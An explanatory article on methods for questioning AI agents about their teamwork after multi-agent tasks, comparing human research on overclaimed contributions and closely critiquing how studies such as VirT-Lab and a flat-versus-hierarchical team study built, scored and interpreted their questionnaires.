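# Asking AI agents to assess their own teamwork after a task, and how far the answers can be trusted

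## Asking AI agents about teamwork they have just finished

After a task is over, researchers who build teams of AI agents sometimes ask each agent how well the team did and how much it and its teammates contributed. The agents answer with ratings or short written replies. The practice is based on interviews with human teams and takes little effort. The answers tend to be fluent and plausible, but it is largely unsettled whether they contain any information about the teamwork.

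*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) includes an example run in which three agents answered a multiple-choice question. It asked where a revolving door, which is convenient for people going both ways, also serves as a security measure. The options were a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York. Each agent first answered alone and picked the bank. In two further rounds the agents could see one another's answers, and none changed its own. The unanimous vote was correct. After a task, the researchers ask every agent to answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, "How well do you think you contributed to the team?"

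The truthful answer is not obvious. Each agent was right and gave sensible reasons, which suggests a 5. But any two of them would still have voted for the bank without the third, so by that measure no single agent contributed anything, which suggests a 1.

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. An agent here is a language model that runs with a role, a memory of the task so far and the ability to send messages or act. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment to complete a task. Software usually provides the memory by storing what each agent wrote and putting some or all of it back into the next prompt, so it is less like a person's memory than the word suggests.

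Muralidharan and colleagues built two kinds of team. In a flat team, three, five or seven agents answer as equals, read one another's answers, revise their own, and decide by majority vote. In a hierarchical team, a leader agent sends instructions to its subordinates, reads their replies and makes the final decision, and it can overrule the majority. By the end of the task, an agent in a flat team has received its teammates' answers and could draw on them when questioned. A subordinate in a hierarchical team works from the question and the leader's instruction, so it can judge its teammates only from whatever record comes with the questionnaire.

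The transcript is the stored record of a run's messages and actions. A self-report is an agent's answer about its own conduct, contribution or confidence, and a peer report is its answer about a teammate.

### Where the method comes from

Team science is the study of what makes human groups work well together. Its researchers often interview team members before a task about what they expect of the team and of their own role, and again afterward about how they thought it went. They use the difference between the two interviews to work out why an outcome changed.

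In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), people searched for information with a partner under four arrangements, some of which included an AI assistant. The questionnaires contained items such as "During the task, I knew what my partner was doing," and a matching item about whether the partner knew what the participant was doing. After all four tasks, each participant also had an individual interview with open questions, because fixed scales miss detail in what people have to say. Muralidharan and colleagues gave their agents a pair of items very similar to those in the questionnaires, asking whether they understood their teammates and whether their teammates understood them.

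Interviews with simulated agents go back at least to Park and colleagues in 2023, whose agents kept up believable daily routines and conversations. Interviews are now a standard tool in newer systems. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) describes VirT-Lab, a program in which a user sets up a scenario in plain language, such as a search for two missing people in a building with six rooms, and watches a team of agents carry it out on a map. Afterwards the user picks an agent and gives it a rating-scale questionnaire about the team's performance, its decisions and the outcome, or types in other questions. VirT-Lab also counts each agent's actions and measures the area it explored and the number of targets it found. A user could compare an agent's account of its work with these records.

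The move from people to models ought to change what researchers claim for the answers, and Muralidharan and colleagues are mostly careful about this. They call their procedure "elicitation probing," treat before-and-after differences as differences between outputs produced in different contexts, and advise caution with words like "perception" and "awareness." (They also write, in the same paper, of assessing the agents' "meta-awareness." The vocabulary of the human interview is hard to leave behind.)

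### How well people judge their own share

People have a poor record of reporting on their own joint work, for reasons that are fairly well understood. In *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (1979, reprinted 1982), Ross and Sicoly start with a case familiar to most researchers, in which two people finish a project and both feel fully entitled to first authorship. They propose that people generally accept more responsibility for a joint product than their collaborators attribute to them.

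In a well-known study, married couples rated their own contributions to household activities such as shopping and child care. Each couple's claims added up to 103% on average, according to *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017). Spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, which is hard to explain by vanity. The more likely explanation is that people notice and recall their own actions more easily than other people's.

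An excess of 3% is small, but it grows with group size. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley predicted this in *Many hands make overlooked work*, because members of a larger group have more of other people's work to overlook. In the cleanest of their experiments, 339 museum visitors joined randomly assigned groups of three or six and squeezed a handgrip as many times as they could in a minute, while a counter in the handgrip recorded the output. Claims summed to 104% in the groups of three and nearly 114% in the groups of six, and to about 123% in those groups of six whose members rated only themselves. The result concerns contribution in the strict sense, and because visitors were randomly assigned, group size itself made the difference.

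The totals are larger and less stable when the work is harder to count. On psychology papers with three to six authors, the coauthors' claims added up to 140%. A later analysis of the same data filled in estimates for the first authors' claims and put the totals at 205% for papers with three authors and 261% for papers with six. Nearly 2,000 online participants recalling groups they had belonged to gave figures of up to 236%. These studies differ in several ways, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to overclaim modestly when the output is fresh and countable and much more when it is neither.

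All of this relies on the fact that shares of one product cannot add up to more than 100%, which lets a researcher detect overclaiming without knowing who did what. The check does not identify who exaggerated, and errors can cancel out to give a total of exactly 100%. It also works only for shares. On the 1-to-5 scale in the revolving-door example, three agents can each answer 5 without contradicting one another, so adding up their answers cannot reveal overclaiming.

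People claim less when they first consider what others did. Attention to other people seems to cause at least part of this drop, not just the need to keep the total within 100%, because MBA students who only gave the size of their group and listed the members' names, with no percentages for anyone else, also lowered their claims. But Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, found that members who had contributed a great deal were less satisfied, and less interested in working together again, after they had considered the others' contributions. Muralidharan and colleagues ask their agents about their own contribution first and their teammates' second, the order more likely to inflate claims in people.

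I doubt that agents would overclaim for the same reason. A person forgets a colleague's late nights or never saw them, whereas an agent in a flat team receives its teammates' messages in the same prompt as its own, and nothing obvious makes its own easier to retrieve. But language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of boasting and polite modesty, and a model might reproduce either. I would not use the human percentages to predict even the direction of an agent's error.

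Researchers can also check self-reports against other people's ratings. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier studies), compares workers' ratings of their own job performance with their supervisors' ratings.

Across 115 samples and 37,752 workers, *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* reports a correlation of .22 between workers' ratings of their own job performance and their supervisors' ratings, or .34 as a corrected estimate, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People's self-ratings are therefore a weak guide to how their supervisors rate them. The figure doesn't cover how people rate their share of one team's product, or how far their teammates agree with them.

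Other raters are not fully reliable either. Another meta-analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's overall performance correlate at only .52. Peers appear to agree with one another less than supervisors do. So when a self-report and a peer report disagree, the peer report may be the wrong one.

### What an agent's answer might be

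Suppose one of the three agents in the revolving-door run rates its contribution 5 and adds that it offered clear reasoning and worked well with the team. That answer could have come about in at least three ways.

An agent's answer might be a report of what happened inside the model. In the printed example, the second and third rounds show only the letter each agent chose, so a reader cannot tell whether an agent worked through the question again or went along with the others. An agent with some access to its own processing could in principle report which it did.

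The answer might instead summarize the transcript. The model reads that this agent chose the bank, that the bank was the team's answer and that the explanation was sound, then gives a matching rating. Such an answer can be accurate and useful, but anyone else who read the transcript could have given it.

The agent's answer might also be a stock phrase. People writing about teamwork often say that everybody contributed and communication was good, and a model could produce a sentence like that after any task, even one that went badly.

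The stock phrase is the easiest of these to test for. Researchers can keep the questions fixed and change the record, for instance by swapping in a run where teammates corrected the agent's mistake, or by deleting the agent's messages. If the rating stays at 5, it did not depend on the record. A rougher check is to ask the questions before the task, when the agent has no teamwork to report. Muralidharan and colleagues' agents were already extremely confident at that stage.

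*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) provides some evidence on how closely a model's answers follow the text it receives. Each agent got a profile of its own behavior and the same three questions, and could not see any other agent's private history. Agents built to develop distinct habits gave distinct answers and cited their numbers correctly. For example, an impulsive agent rated itself 0.55 above the group on risk-taking. The comparison agents all described themselves as balanced and much like everyone else. The overlap between answers, measured as the proportion of distinct words that two answers share, was 0.267 for the agents with distinct habits and 0.391 for the comparison agents.

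The distinct answers fit the summary reading well. The uniform ones look like stock phrases, but "balanced" would have been accurate if the comparison agents' profiles were close to the group average. The result concerns only the agents' wording, since nobody measured contribution to a task.

Telling a summary from an inner report requires a different comparison, which this reference calls a non-participant control. A model that took no part in the task reads the transcript and answers the same questions. If its ratings match the agent's, the ratings give no evidence that taking part added anything. If they differ, the explanation may still be ordinary. The agent may have had private notes or a role description that the control lacked, or the model may rate text more favorably when it is labeled "you." A fair control needs the same text the agent had, with only the label changed.

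However, a control that is a copy of the same model reading the same transcript repeats much of the agent's computation, so matching answers do not quite rule out that the agent is reporting on its own inner workings. A sharper test would ask about something that is not in the transcript but that an experiment can settle. For example, researchers could ask the agent whether it would have kept its answer without seeing its teammates' messages, then rerun the task many times without those messages and count how often the answer stays the same. If the agent predicted the result better than a different model with the same transcript, that would be evidence of some special access to its own workings, though a modest kind, since a model may simply be good at guessing what a copy of itself would do.

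### Repeatable, and about what?

None of these readings settles whether the answers are useful, because a summary can be wrong and a stock phrase can happen to be true. Their usefulness depends on three further questions, and people often mistake results on one for results on another.

An agent given the same transcript twice may answer 4 the first time and 5 the second, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and Muralidharan and colleagues ran theirs at a setting that allows it. A rating that varies at random cannot closely track anything. But repeatability alone is little evidence that a rating is accurate, since an agent that always answers 5 is perfectly repeatable. Human raters also agree with their own earlier ratings more than they agree with one another.

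Checking whether the agents' answers match their contributions requires an independent measure of what each agent added to the result, one that doesn't rely on any agent's account.

Agents' ratings need to be checked separately against the team's success and each agent's contribution. In the revolving-door run, an agent that rates the team's performance 5 is right, but the rating doesn't show who did the work. Conversely, an agent that argues for the correct answer and loses the vote may deserve a high mark for its own reasoning even though the team failed. Success is easy to check when a question has an answer key. Contribution is harder, because the researcher has to decide beforehand whether an agent that gave a correct but redundant answer contributed a great deal or nothing.

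## How a post-task questionnaire is built and given

A researcher has to define "contribution" before writing any questions. Otherwise, one agent may rate the quality of its reasoning and another its effect on the vote, and both ratings end up in the same average.

### Choosing what to measure

Psychologists call what a questionnaire is meant to measure its construct. Examples include an agent's contribution, the team's success, its coordination, and its members' trust in one another. Anyone repeating a study needs a written definition of the construct and a written description of the independent measure that the researcher will use to check the ratings. An agent's contribution, for example, might be defined as how much worse the team's result would have been without it.

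Research on human teams offers tested questions for many constructs, such as psychological safety, the sense that members can speak up and take risks without punishment. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people answered Edmondson's seven-item psychological safety scale after a group task, rating statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

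Nobody seems to have given a team of agents an established team scale in its original wording after a task. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *CollabSim*. They ask agents about shared mental models, meaning teammates' common understanding of the task and of one another's intentions, but they use open questions they wrote themselves from the theory. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) adapts tested items on trust and collaboration, but for a simulation of conflict between groups.

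Even a well-tested scale would need to be tested again on agents. A person who speaks up risks embarrassment or a bad review, but it is unclear what an agent risks. If an agent agrees that its team is safe to speak up in, the answer may be a stock phrase.

Some aspects of teamwork can be measured without asking the agent. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) takes eight dimensions of teamwork from research on human teams and turns each into situations with an outcome that code can check. In the tests of emotional intelligence, a scripted colleague who holds a key fact becomes upset and withdraws, and the agent has to bring that colleague back into the work. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 45% of these tests. The paper counts only tasks that a model can solve alone when given all the facts, so a failure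 points to the model's conduct in the team. The results cover conduct and success, not self-report, but an agent's answers to a questionnaire given after such a test could be checked against the known outcome.

### Writing the items

VirT-Lab, the simulation program described earlier, has one of the most complete published interviews for agents. Almutairi and colleagues print its 24 questions. Three are factual, and the other 21 are rating questions of four types.

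| Type of item | Number | What it asks | What can check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 3 | Name and role, team composition, success or failure | The setup file and the mission log |
| Own view of the team | 7 | Did the team coordinate? Could you depend on it? | Partly the log, partly nothing |
| A teammate's view of the team | 8 | Would the teammate say the team coordinated? | The teammate's own rating |
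| Peer report | 3 | Did the teammate lead, or keep others on task? | The log and other teammates' ratings |
| A teammate's view of the agent | 3 | Would the teammate say you led? | The teammate's peer report |

The factual items come first and are the easiest to check. If a medic agent in a team of three describes a team of five, its rating of the team's coordination deserves little weight. A researcher can decide in advance to flag or exclude such interviews, and should publish the rule and the number of interviews excluded. A correct answer is weaker evidence about the agent's ratings, because its prompt may name its role and teammates.

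A question about whether the team succeeded also needs a definition of success. In VirT-Lab's rescue scenario, the team has to bring 35 victims to a hospital within 2,000 time steps. Teams of four agents on the hardest test map rescued 34 on average. An agent whose team rescued 34 might reasonably say the team had succeeded, but under the strict rule that answer would be wrong. VirT-Lab also has a language model write the code that checks whether a mission succeeded, so a person should inspect that code before using it to mark an agent's answer wrong.

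In the paired items, the agent gives its own view and then predicts what a teammate would say. Suppose the medic rates the team's coordination 8 and predicts that the engineer would say 5. The engineer answers the same questions, so researchers can check the prediction against the engineer's rating. Almutairi and colleagues connect these items to theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, but they report average ratings, not how often the predictions were right. A correct prediction also may not require insight into the teammate, because when all the agents run on the same model, each can often predict a teammate's rating by repeating its own. The paired items are informative only if the agent's predictions are closer to the teammate's ratings than its own ratings are.

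The questionnaire has no direct question about how much the agent itself contributed. The closest are the leadership questions, which are about the teammate or the teammate's opinion of the agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) has a suitable pair of items in its scale for people who work with an AI partner. People rate "I contributed to achieving the common goal" and the matching statement about the AI partner from 1 to 6. A researcher could give both items to agents, but every agent could claim the maximum because the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. VirT-Lab counts each agent's work, so a researcher could check the answer to a stricter question, such as "How many victims did you find?"

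The wording of the printed interview also causes some trouble for anyone who wants to reuse it:

- The same placeholder stands for the agent's own role in the first question and apparently for a teammate's role later on. With two teammates, a reader cannot tell which of them an item concerned.
- Two of the items about coordination are word for word the same. This is probably a slip, though it could serve as a small test of repeatability.
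- Only one item states the scale, which runs from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree," while the items ask "to what extent" something happened.
- Every rating item opens with a reminder of the mission's success or failure, which invites the agent to rate the outcome again under another name.

To repeat the questionnaire, another researcher would need every question exactly as the agent received it, in order, with the names filled in and the rating scale included.

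### Deciding when to ask and what the agent sees

A questionnaire given only at the end records a view formed after the result is known. Some studies therefore ask during the task as well. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), 66 people stopped at checkpoints to say whether they and their partner were, for instance, still figuring out what to do or already clear and working on it. The researchers compared these answers with notes the participants made after the session. The same comparison with agents would show how much an agent changes its account once it knows the outcome.

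Chen and colleagues question their agents after every action. They ask how the agent sees the task, what it thinks its partners are trying to do and what it plans to do next. They also collect a score for its confidence that the team shares an understanding. In one task, an investment game, each agent puts money into a private investment or a group pool. When teams of agents with instructions drawn from collaboration theory grew from three to nine members, the share of investments going to the pool fell from 83.1% to 64.3% for agents running on Claude 4.6 Sonnet, while their average confidence rose from 0.81 to 0.86. For agents running on Qwen3.6, the share fell from 56.8% to zero, while confidence stayed nearly the same, going from 0.90 to 0.91.

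Chen and colleagues found in the logs that agents tended to converge on private investment for fear that others would exploit them. The agents may have understood one another perfectly well and agreed not to cooperate, in which case they weren't bluffing about their teamwork. The result concerns their confidence in a shared understanding, not their contribution, which shows why a questionnaire has to define precisely what it measures. The result would also be hard to repeat from the question templates alone, because they contain no request for a number.

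Asking an agent questions during a task can change its behavior, because an agent that has just called its team well coordinated may act on that statement. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) avoids this with "side queries," which add each question to the agent's current context and record the answer, but leave both out of what the agent reads next. Each agent answers five questions before receiving a message from a municipality, writes three reactions to it, and answers the same five questions again, for a total of 13 model calls per agent. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* instead copies an agent's state and questions the copy, 46,240 times in all.

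Questions asked after the task can't disturb the work, but one answer can still influence the next. VirT-Lab adds each question to a running chat, so an agent that has just written "we failed" may give ratings that match that verdict. *Persona Generators* (2026), which studies invented characters rather than teams, instead resets the agent's memory after every question. It uses Concordia, a library for simulations with language-model agents that was introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). For a team questionnaire, the reset has to restore the agent's memory as it stood when the task ended, because an agent with an empty memory would have no teamwork to report. A running chat is closer to a human interview and allows follow-up questions, but the agent's ratings may agree with one another simply because it can see its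 earlier ones.

The agents should answer separately for a similar reason. If they reply in a shared chat, the second agent reads the first one's answer before giving its own, so agreement between them is weak evidence. AgentSociety, a framework for large simulations from Piao, Yan and colleagues, makes separate questioning easy. The *Society Module* documentation for its second version lists a built-in questionnaire function, and a sample program in the framework's guide questions the agents one at a time, asking each of them every survey question. The sample questions are about satisfaction and quality of life, so a researcher would have to supply the ones about teamwork.

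An agent's answers are limited by what it can read while it fills in the questionnaire. If it sees only its own messages, it can describe what it did but can barely judge its teammates. A summary of the run covers everyone, but it reflects its writer's view of what mattered. If the writer describes the medic as the team's leader, the agents probably will too. The full transcript avoids that problem but may include conversations the agent never saw during the task, in which case its ratings describe the whole record rather than the task as the agent encountered it.

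Many agents rely on software that searches a store of memories and retrieves those that seem relevant. In *Lyfe Agents* (2023), an agent prepares for an interview by summarizing the 15 memories most relevant to the opening question. Opening with a question about leadership instead of communication could therefore give the agent different material for the whole interview. The researchers also asked each question three times to see how consistent the answers were. The record of each answer should include the full text sent to the model, with any retrieved memories, and the model's version and randomness setting.

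### Turning replies into scores

Agents often reply with a sentence when asked for a number. Asked for a score out of 10, an agent might write, "We rescued 30 of the 35 victims, so I would say 8." A program that takes the first number records 30, and if it then discards scores above 10, it loses the valid answer of 8. It is safer to require a fixed format, keep the original reply and have a person check a sample of the extracted scores.

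The order of the rating and the reason also matters. VirT-Lab asks for a rating and then a justification. A language model generates text in order, so a justification written after the rating cannot have helped produce it. Asking for the reason first lets the model base its rating on it, though the stated reason may still not be what determined the rating. Both orders are workable, but they produce different data, so researchers should report which one they used.

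The questionnaire needs a rule for refusals. Suppose 30 agents have to rate a teammate, and 20 give a 6 while 10 reply that they never worked with that teammate. The average of the ratings is 6. If the program records each refusal as a zero, the average drops to 4, a score that no agent gave. If it repeats the question until every agent produces a number, the results hide that a third of the agents had no basis for a rating. A better design offers an explicit "cannot judge" option and counts refusals and malformed replies separately for each condition. Almutairi and colleagues explain that VirT-Lab prompts an agent again when it proposes an impossible action, but they give no corresponding rule for interview answers.

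Published scales often include reversed items, for which agreement means something bad. A team scale might contain "My teammates ignored my messages." On a 7-point scale, the researcher subtracts the answer from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, before averaging it with the rest. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) applies the published scoring rules, including reversal, to agents' answers on a 16-item scale of security behavior and averages the items into four subscales. Reversed items help expose an agent that agrees with everything. VirT-Lab's 21 rating items lack this check because a higher number is the favorable answer to all of them.

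The last step is to combine the scores. *GroupAffect-4* (2026), a dataset of people working in groups of four, is a good model for peer reports. Each member rates their trust in each of the other three, which gives up to 12 ratings per group for each task, and each rating records who gave it and who received it. A researcher can then average the ratings a member received to see how teammates regard that member, or the ratings a member gave to see how generously that member rates others. Averaging all 12 into one team score would lose both kinds of information.

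Teammates' answers are also not independent, because they come from the same run. If three agents each complete VirT-Lab's interview after every one of 20 missions, with a new team for each mission, the study collects at least 1,260 ratings from only 20 teams. Researchers usually average the answers within each team, then compare conditions using those averages. Publishing the individual answers, labeled by agent, team and condition, lets other researchers combine them differently.

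### VirT-Lab's agents and human rescue teams

Almutairi and colleagues compared their agents' ratings with human ones. The human ratings come from an earlier experiment in which teams of three carried out search-and-rescue missions in the video game Minecraft, with guidance from AI advisers. A transporter moved victims to the hospital, a medic stabilized the critical cases and an engineer cleared blocked paths. The researchers used VirT-Lab to simulate the same roles 20 times with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. They gave the agents the human participants' average traits and set their trust in teammates high in ten runs and low in the other ten. After each run, the agents answered a modified version of the human survey.

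The agents gave lower average ratings than the people on all six dimensions: communication, coordination, trust, emerging leadership, team processes and the team's belief in its own ability. The gaps were largest for coordination and leadership and smallest for trust. Almutairi and colleagues present the averages only in a chart. They compare ratings grouped by dimension but report no comparison of the written justifications or the factual answers, so the results show how agents rate teamwork but not what any of them contributed.

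The human surveys used different scales, so the researchers converted the answers to a range of 1 to 10. A straight-line conversion would turn a 4 out of 5 into 7.75, for example, but the same person might not have chosen 7 or 8 on the longer scale. Part of the gap could therefore come from the conversion.

Almutairi and colleagues take the lower ratings to mean that the simulated teams had weaker team dynamics than the human ones. They suggest that the agents lacked a shared history and communicated less as scenarios became more complex. This interpretation assumes the ratings are accurate, but the comparison cannot establish that because the people rated different missions. The lower ratings may also result from VirT-Lab's standard mission prompt, which includes an instruction to contact teammates only when essential. An agent that followed this instruction could honestly report little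 coordination.

Limited coordination may not have mattered much either. In a separate test on an easy map, teams of five agents rescued all 35 victims in an average of about 731 steps with messages and 718 without. The difference is too small to interpret with only three runs of each version, but the teams clearly could finish the task without messages. A low rating for communication could therefore be accurate without indicating whether a team succeeded.

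*VIRT-LAB* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system by Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues, compares what agent and human teams said during their missions. The agents expressed agreement 370% more often than the people did and almost never acknowledged what a teammate had said. They still rated their teams lower than people rated theirs, which is some evidence that the ratings didn't merely continue the polite tone of the messages.

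The two papers also differ on which gap was smallest. The earlier paper reports that it was trust in the navigation directions, and the later one reports that it was trust in the team. The interview's phrase "the team's recommendations" could fit either label, and the printed questionnaire does not assign its items to the six dimensions. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to guess which answers to average.

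Participants in VirT-Lab's user study raised a more basic doubt about the interviews. One of the 12 said the agents' answers felt "GPT-like" and "didn't always match what they did." Another said that answers tied to actual events would be easier to trust. The mission log already records those events, so a researcher could test the complaint by comparing each peer rating for leadership with the number of conversations the rated teammate started.

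## A study of flat and hierarchical teams, question by question

Muralidharan and colleagues gave their teams questions with known answers, so the agents' ratings can be compared with their teams' accuracy. They report that flat teams were more accurate, that ratings fell after the task, and that agents were overconfident about their teams. The accuracy result is a count of correct answers, but the claims about ratings depend on how the researchers interpreted a few short questions, and several of those interpretations don't match their own tables.

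The paper dates from October 2025. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) still cited it as a preprint in September 2026.

### The teams and their tasks

The agents ran on open versions of LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek R1, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose this size because all four families include it and because they wanted to study team design rather than reach the highest possible score. These models are far less capable than the best models of 2026. Agachan and colleagues, for comparison, built their teams from models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small model may struggle with the questionnaire as well as the task, so its ratings are weak evidence of how a current model would answer.

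The questions came from four datasets. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and Social IQa is about people's motives and interactions. For Implicit Hate, the agents classified social media posts as implicit hate, explicit hate or neither. All four are old enough that the models may have seen the answers in training, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

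Flat teams went through two to four rounds, whatever their size. The smaller hierarchical team had a leader and three subordinates. The larger one had a leader, two managers and two subordinates under each manager. Some teams received personas, short descriptions such as a white man aged 18 to 24 with a blue-collar job. Gender, age, ethnicity and occupation combine into 48 personas, and the researchers tested 15 combinations for each type of team, ranging from teams with very similar members to teams with very different ones. "Diversity" in the paper means differences between these personas, and the agents in a diverse team all ran on the same model.

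### Which teams were more accurate

Flat teams scored higher in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset in the main accuracy table. The exception was Mistral on Implicit Hate, where flat teams got 36% right and hierarchical teams got 41%. Muralidharan and colleagues put the average advantage of flat teams at 5.26 percentage points, but the 16 gaps in the table average about 8.2. Their breakdown by dataset gives advantages of 9.54, 5.89, 0.89 and −1.38 points, which average about 3.7. They don't explain which runs went into each figure.

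The effect sizes in the breakdown also imply that it rests on only four pairs of scores per dataset, one for each model. With so few pairs, the CommonsenseQA difference (t = 2.69) is below the usual two-sided significance threshold of 3.18, although the researchers mark it as significant.

A larger problem is that the two kinds of hierarchical team performed very differently. Teams with a single leader beat teams with an added layer of managers by about 8 points on Implicit Hate and by 20 to 22 points on the other three datasets. The researchers don't state how they combined the two sets of results in the main table. Hierarchical teams scored 64.5% on CommonsenseQA across the four models. If that is an equal average of the two kinds, the single-leader teams would have scored about 75%, the same as the flat teams. By the same calculation, single-leader teams would be level with flat teams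 or slightly ahead on the other datasets. The whole advantage of flat teams could therefore come from the poor results of the teams with managers.

A study using newer models gives flat teams some support, though on a very different task. Agachan and colleagues had flat and hierarchical teams write business reports on 43 laptops, with one report per laptop from each kind of team. The teams differed only in whether a manager agent could send work back for revision. A panel of five models rated the flat teams' reports as more useful and more clearly written. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, and the gap appeared when the writer agent revised them. The writer kept most of its text and added words such as "may" and "could." Both kinds of team were almost perfect on the laptops' technical specifications, which a program could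 check.

Agachan and colleagues also cite OrgAgent, a layered system whose developers found that hierarchy did better on reading comprehension and on questions that require combining several facts. So the better structure probably depends on the task and on what the leader is allowed to do. All of these results concern the success or quality of the team's work, not what individual agents contributed.

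### Before and after the task

Muralidharan and colleagues first asked each agent two open questions, about the team's goal and its own role in the team. They analyzed only the wording of the answers, looking for words that one kind of team used unusually often, and took these words to reveal how agents "internalize" their objectives. A simpler explanation is that the agents repeated their instructions. "Provided" was typical of hierarchical teams, and the leader's prompt includes an instruction to delegate so that its team members can "provide you with useful information." The lists for hierarchical teams without personas also include the numerals 1 and 2, probably because some agents numbered their replies.

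The agents answered the other three questions before the task with confidence ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers matched each question with one from the later questionnaire and found that ratings were lower after the task in all team settings.

| Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|
| How confident are you about executing your role? | How well did you contribute? |
| How confident are you in your team executing the task? | How well did your team members contribute? |
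| How confident are you that the team can integrate diverse perspectives? | Were you able to understand your team members? |

The questions in each matched pair are about different things. An agent might be certain that it can follow its leader's instructions, follow them perfectly, and then see the leader ignore its answer. It could truthfully rate its confidence 5 and its contribution 2 without having changed its mind. In the second pair, the earlier question is about the whole team and the later one is about the agent's teammates. The later questionnaire also has a question about how well the team performed, which would have been a better match.

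In the last pair, an agent could understand every message from its teammates even if the team failed to combine their ideas. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the later answers show difficulty integrating diverse perspectives, but none of the six later questions is about that. The fall in ratings may be real, but the researchers would have to ask the same question before and after the task to find out whether it lowered the agents' confidence.

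### The six questions after the task

The researchers compared flat and hierarchical teams on each later question, and then compared teams with and without personas. The t value in the table below measures the difference between flat and hierarchical teams relative to its random variation. With a large sample, values above about 2 or below about -2 count as statistically significant. The researchers don't explain the signs, but their description of the ratings before the task implies that a negative value means flat teams gave higher ratings.

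| Question | Flat against hierarchical | Change with personas, flat | Change with personas, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How did the team perform? | No clear difference (t = −0.387) | −0.288 | −0.136 |
| 2. How well did you contribute? | Flat higher (t = −9.150) | −0.035, not significant | +0.250 |
| 3. How well did your team members contribute? | Flat higher (t = −15.886) | −0.010, not significant | −0.160 |
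| 4. Did you understand your team members? | Flat higher (t = −6.955) | +0.220 | −0.253 |
| 5. Did they understand you? | Hierarchical higher (t = 35.531) | −0.393 | −0.492 |
| 6. Could you have come up with the group's solutions? | Hierarchical higher (t = 18.986) | +0.272 | +0.259 |

In the main text, Muralidharan and colleagues write that flat teams had a stronger sense of individual achievement, while hierarchical teams had a more positive view of the team's contribution. But in the table, agents in flat teams rated both their own contribution and their teammates' higher. Reversing the signs would not resolve the contradiction, because hierarchical teams would then be higher on both. They describe the two results correctly in the appendix.

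The agents in flat teams may have rated each other higher simply because they had read their teammates' answers. Subordinates in hierarchical teams had not, so a middling rating from one of them may have been a guess. That would also explain why agents in hierarchical teams gave lower ratings for understanding their teammates.

However, they gave higher ratings for being understood, and the researchers combine the two questions into a single claim that hierarchical teams had better "comprehension." Separate averages for leaders and subordinates would help, because in the smaller hierarchical team only the leader read everyone's answers, so only it was in a good position to judge whether it understood the others.

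The t values don't show how large any of these differences were. A gap of a tenth of a point can produce a t of 35 if there are enough answers, and the researchers don't report how many they collected. If they counted every agent's answer separately, the t values are probably too high, because teammates' answers aren't independent.

Question 6 is awkwardly phrased, but it asks whether the agent could have come up with the group's solutions. An agent that answers 5 is therefore claiming that it could have managed without the team. The researchers read a high rating as willingness to keep working with the team, and suggest that the higher ratings in hierarchical teams may show reliance on the leader. This is their strangest interpretation, because the agent's claim is closer to the opposite of reliance.

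Read literally, question 6 is one of the more useful items because a researcher could check the answer by giving the same task to the same model working alone and seeing whether it reaches the team's solution. Muralidharan and colleagues ran single agents on two of the datasets but published only how much personas changed those agents' accuracy, not how accurate the agents were without personas.

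The discussion of personas doesn't match the table either. According to the appendix, personas improved agents' views of their team's contribution and comprehension in both structures and reduced their willingness to continue with the team. In the table, ratings of teammates' contribution fell in hierarchical teams and barely changed in flat ones. Three of the four comprehension ratings fell, and the answers to question 6 rose in both structures. The main text also reports that personas improved perceived contribution in flat teams, but agents' ratings of their own contribution rose only in hierarchical ones.

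### Did the ratings follow the teams' success?

Flat teams were more accurate by the researchers' count, but agents in flat and hierarchical teams rated their team's performance about the same. Even so, the published results don't support the conclusion that the agents couldn't tell a better team from a worse one.

The accuracy results and the agents' ratings may come from different runs. The researchers compared the structures' accuracy on the full test or validation sets of three datasets and on 1,500 posts from Implicit Hate, but they ran the persona teams mostly on samples of 10 to 20%. The chart of ratings after the task pools all agents in all team settings, and the researchers don't say which runs included the questionnaire or whether agents answered it after every question or once after a long series. The timing matters because a rating of 5 is reasonable after one correct answer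 but generous after a series in which the team got half the answers wrong.

The questionnaire may also be unable to detect a difference. In the paper's example from a flat team, three agents answer four of the six questions, and all 12 ratings are 5. If most agents give the top rating, two groups of teams can differ widely in accuracy and still get nearly the same average rating. Agachan and colleagues had this problem when scoring the structure of their reports, because at least 84% scored 4.5 or more out of 5. They found no significant difference between flat and hierarchical teams, then tested whether the scores were close enough to call equivalent. They could rule out a difference of 0.35 standard deviations but not one of 0.20. A t of −0.387 therefore doesn't establish that agents in flat and hierarchical teams rated their performance equally.

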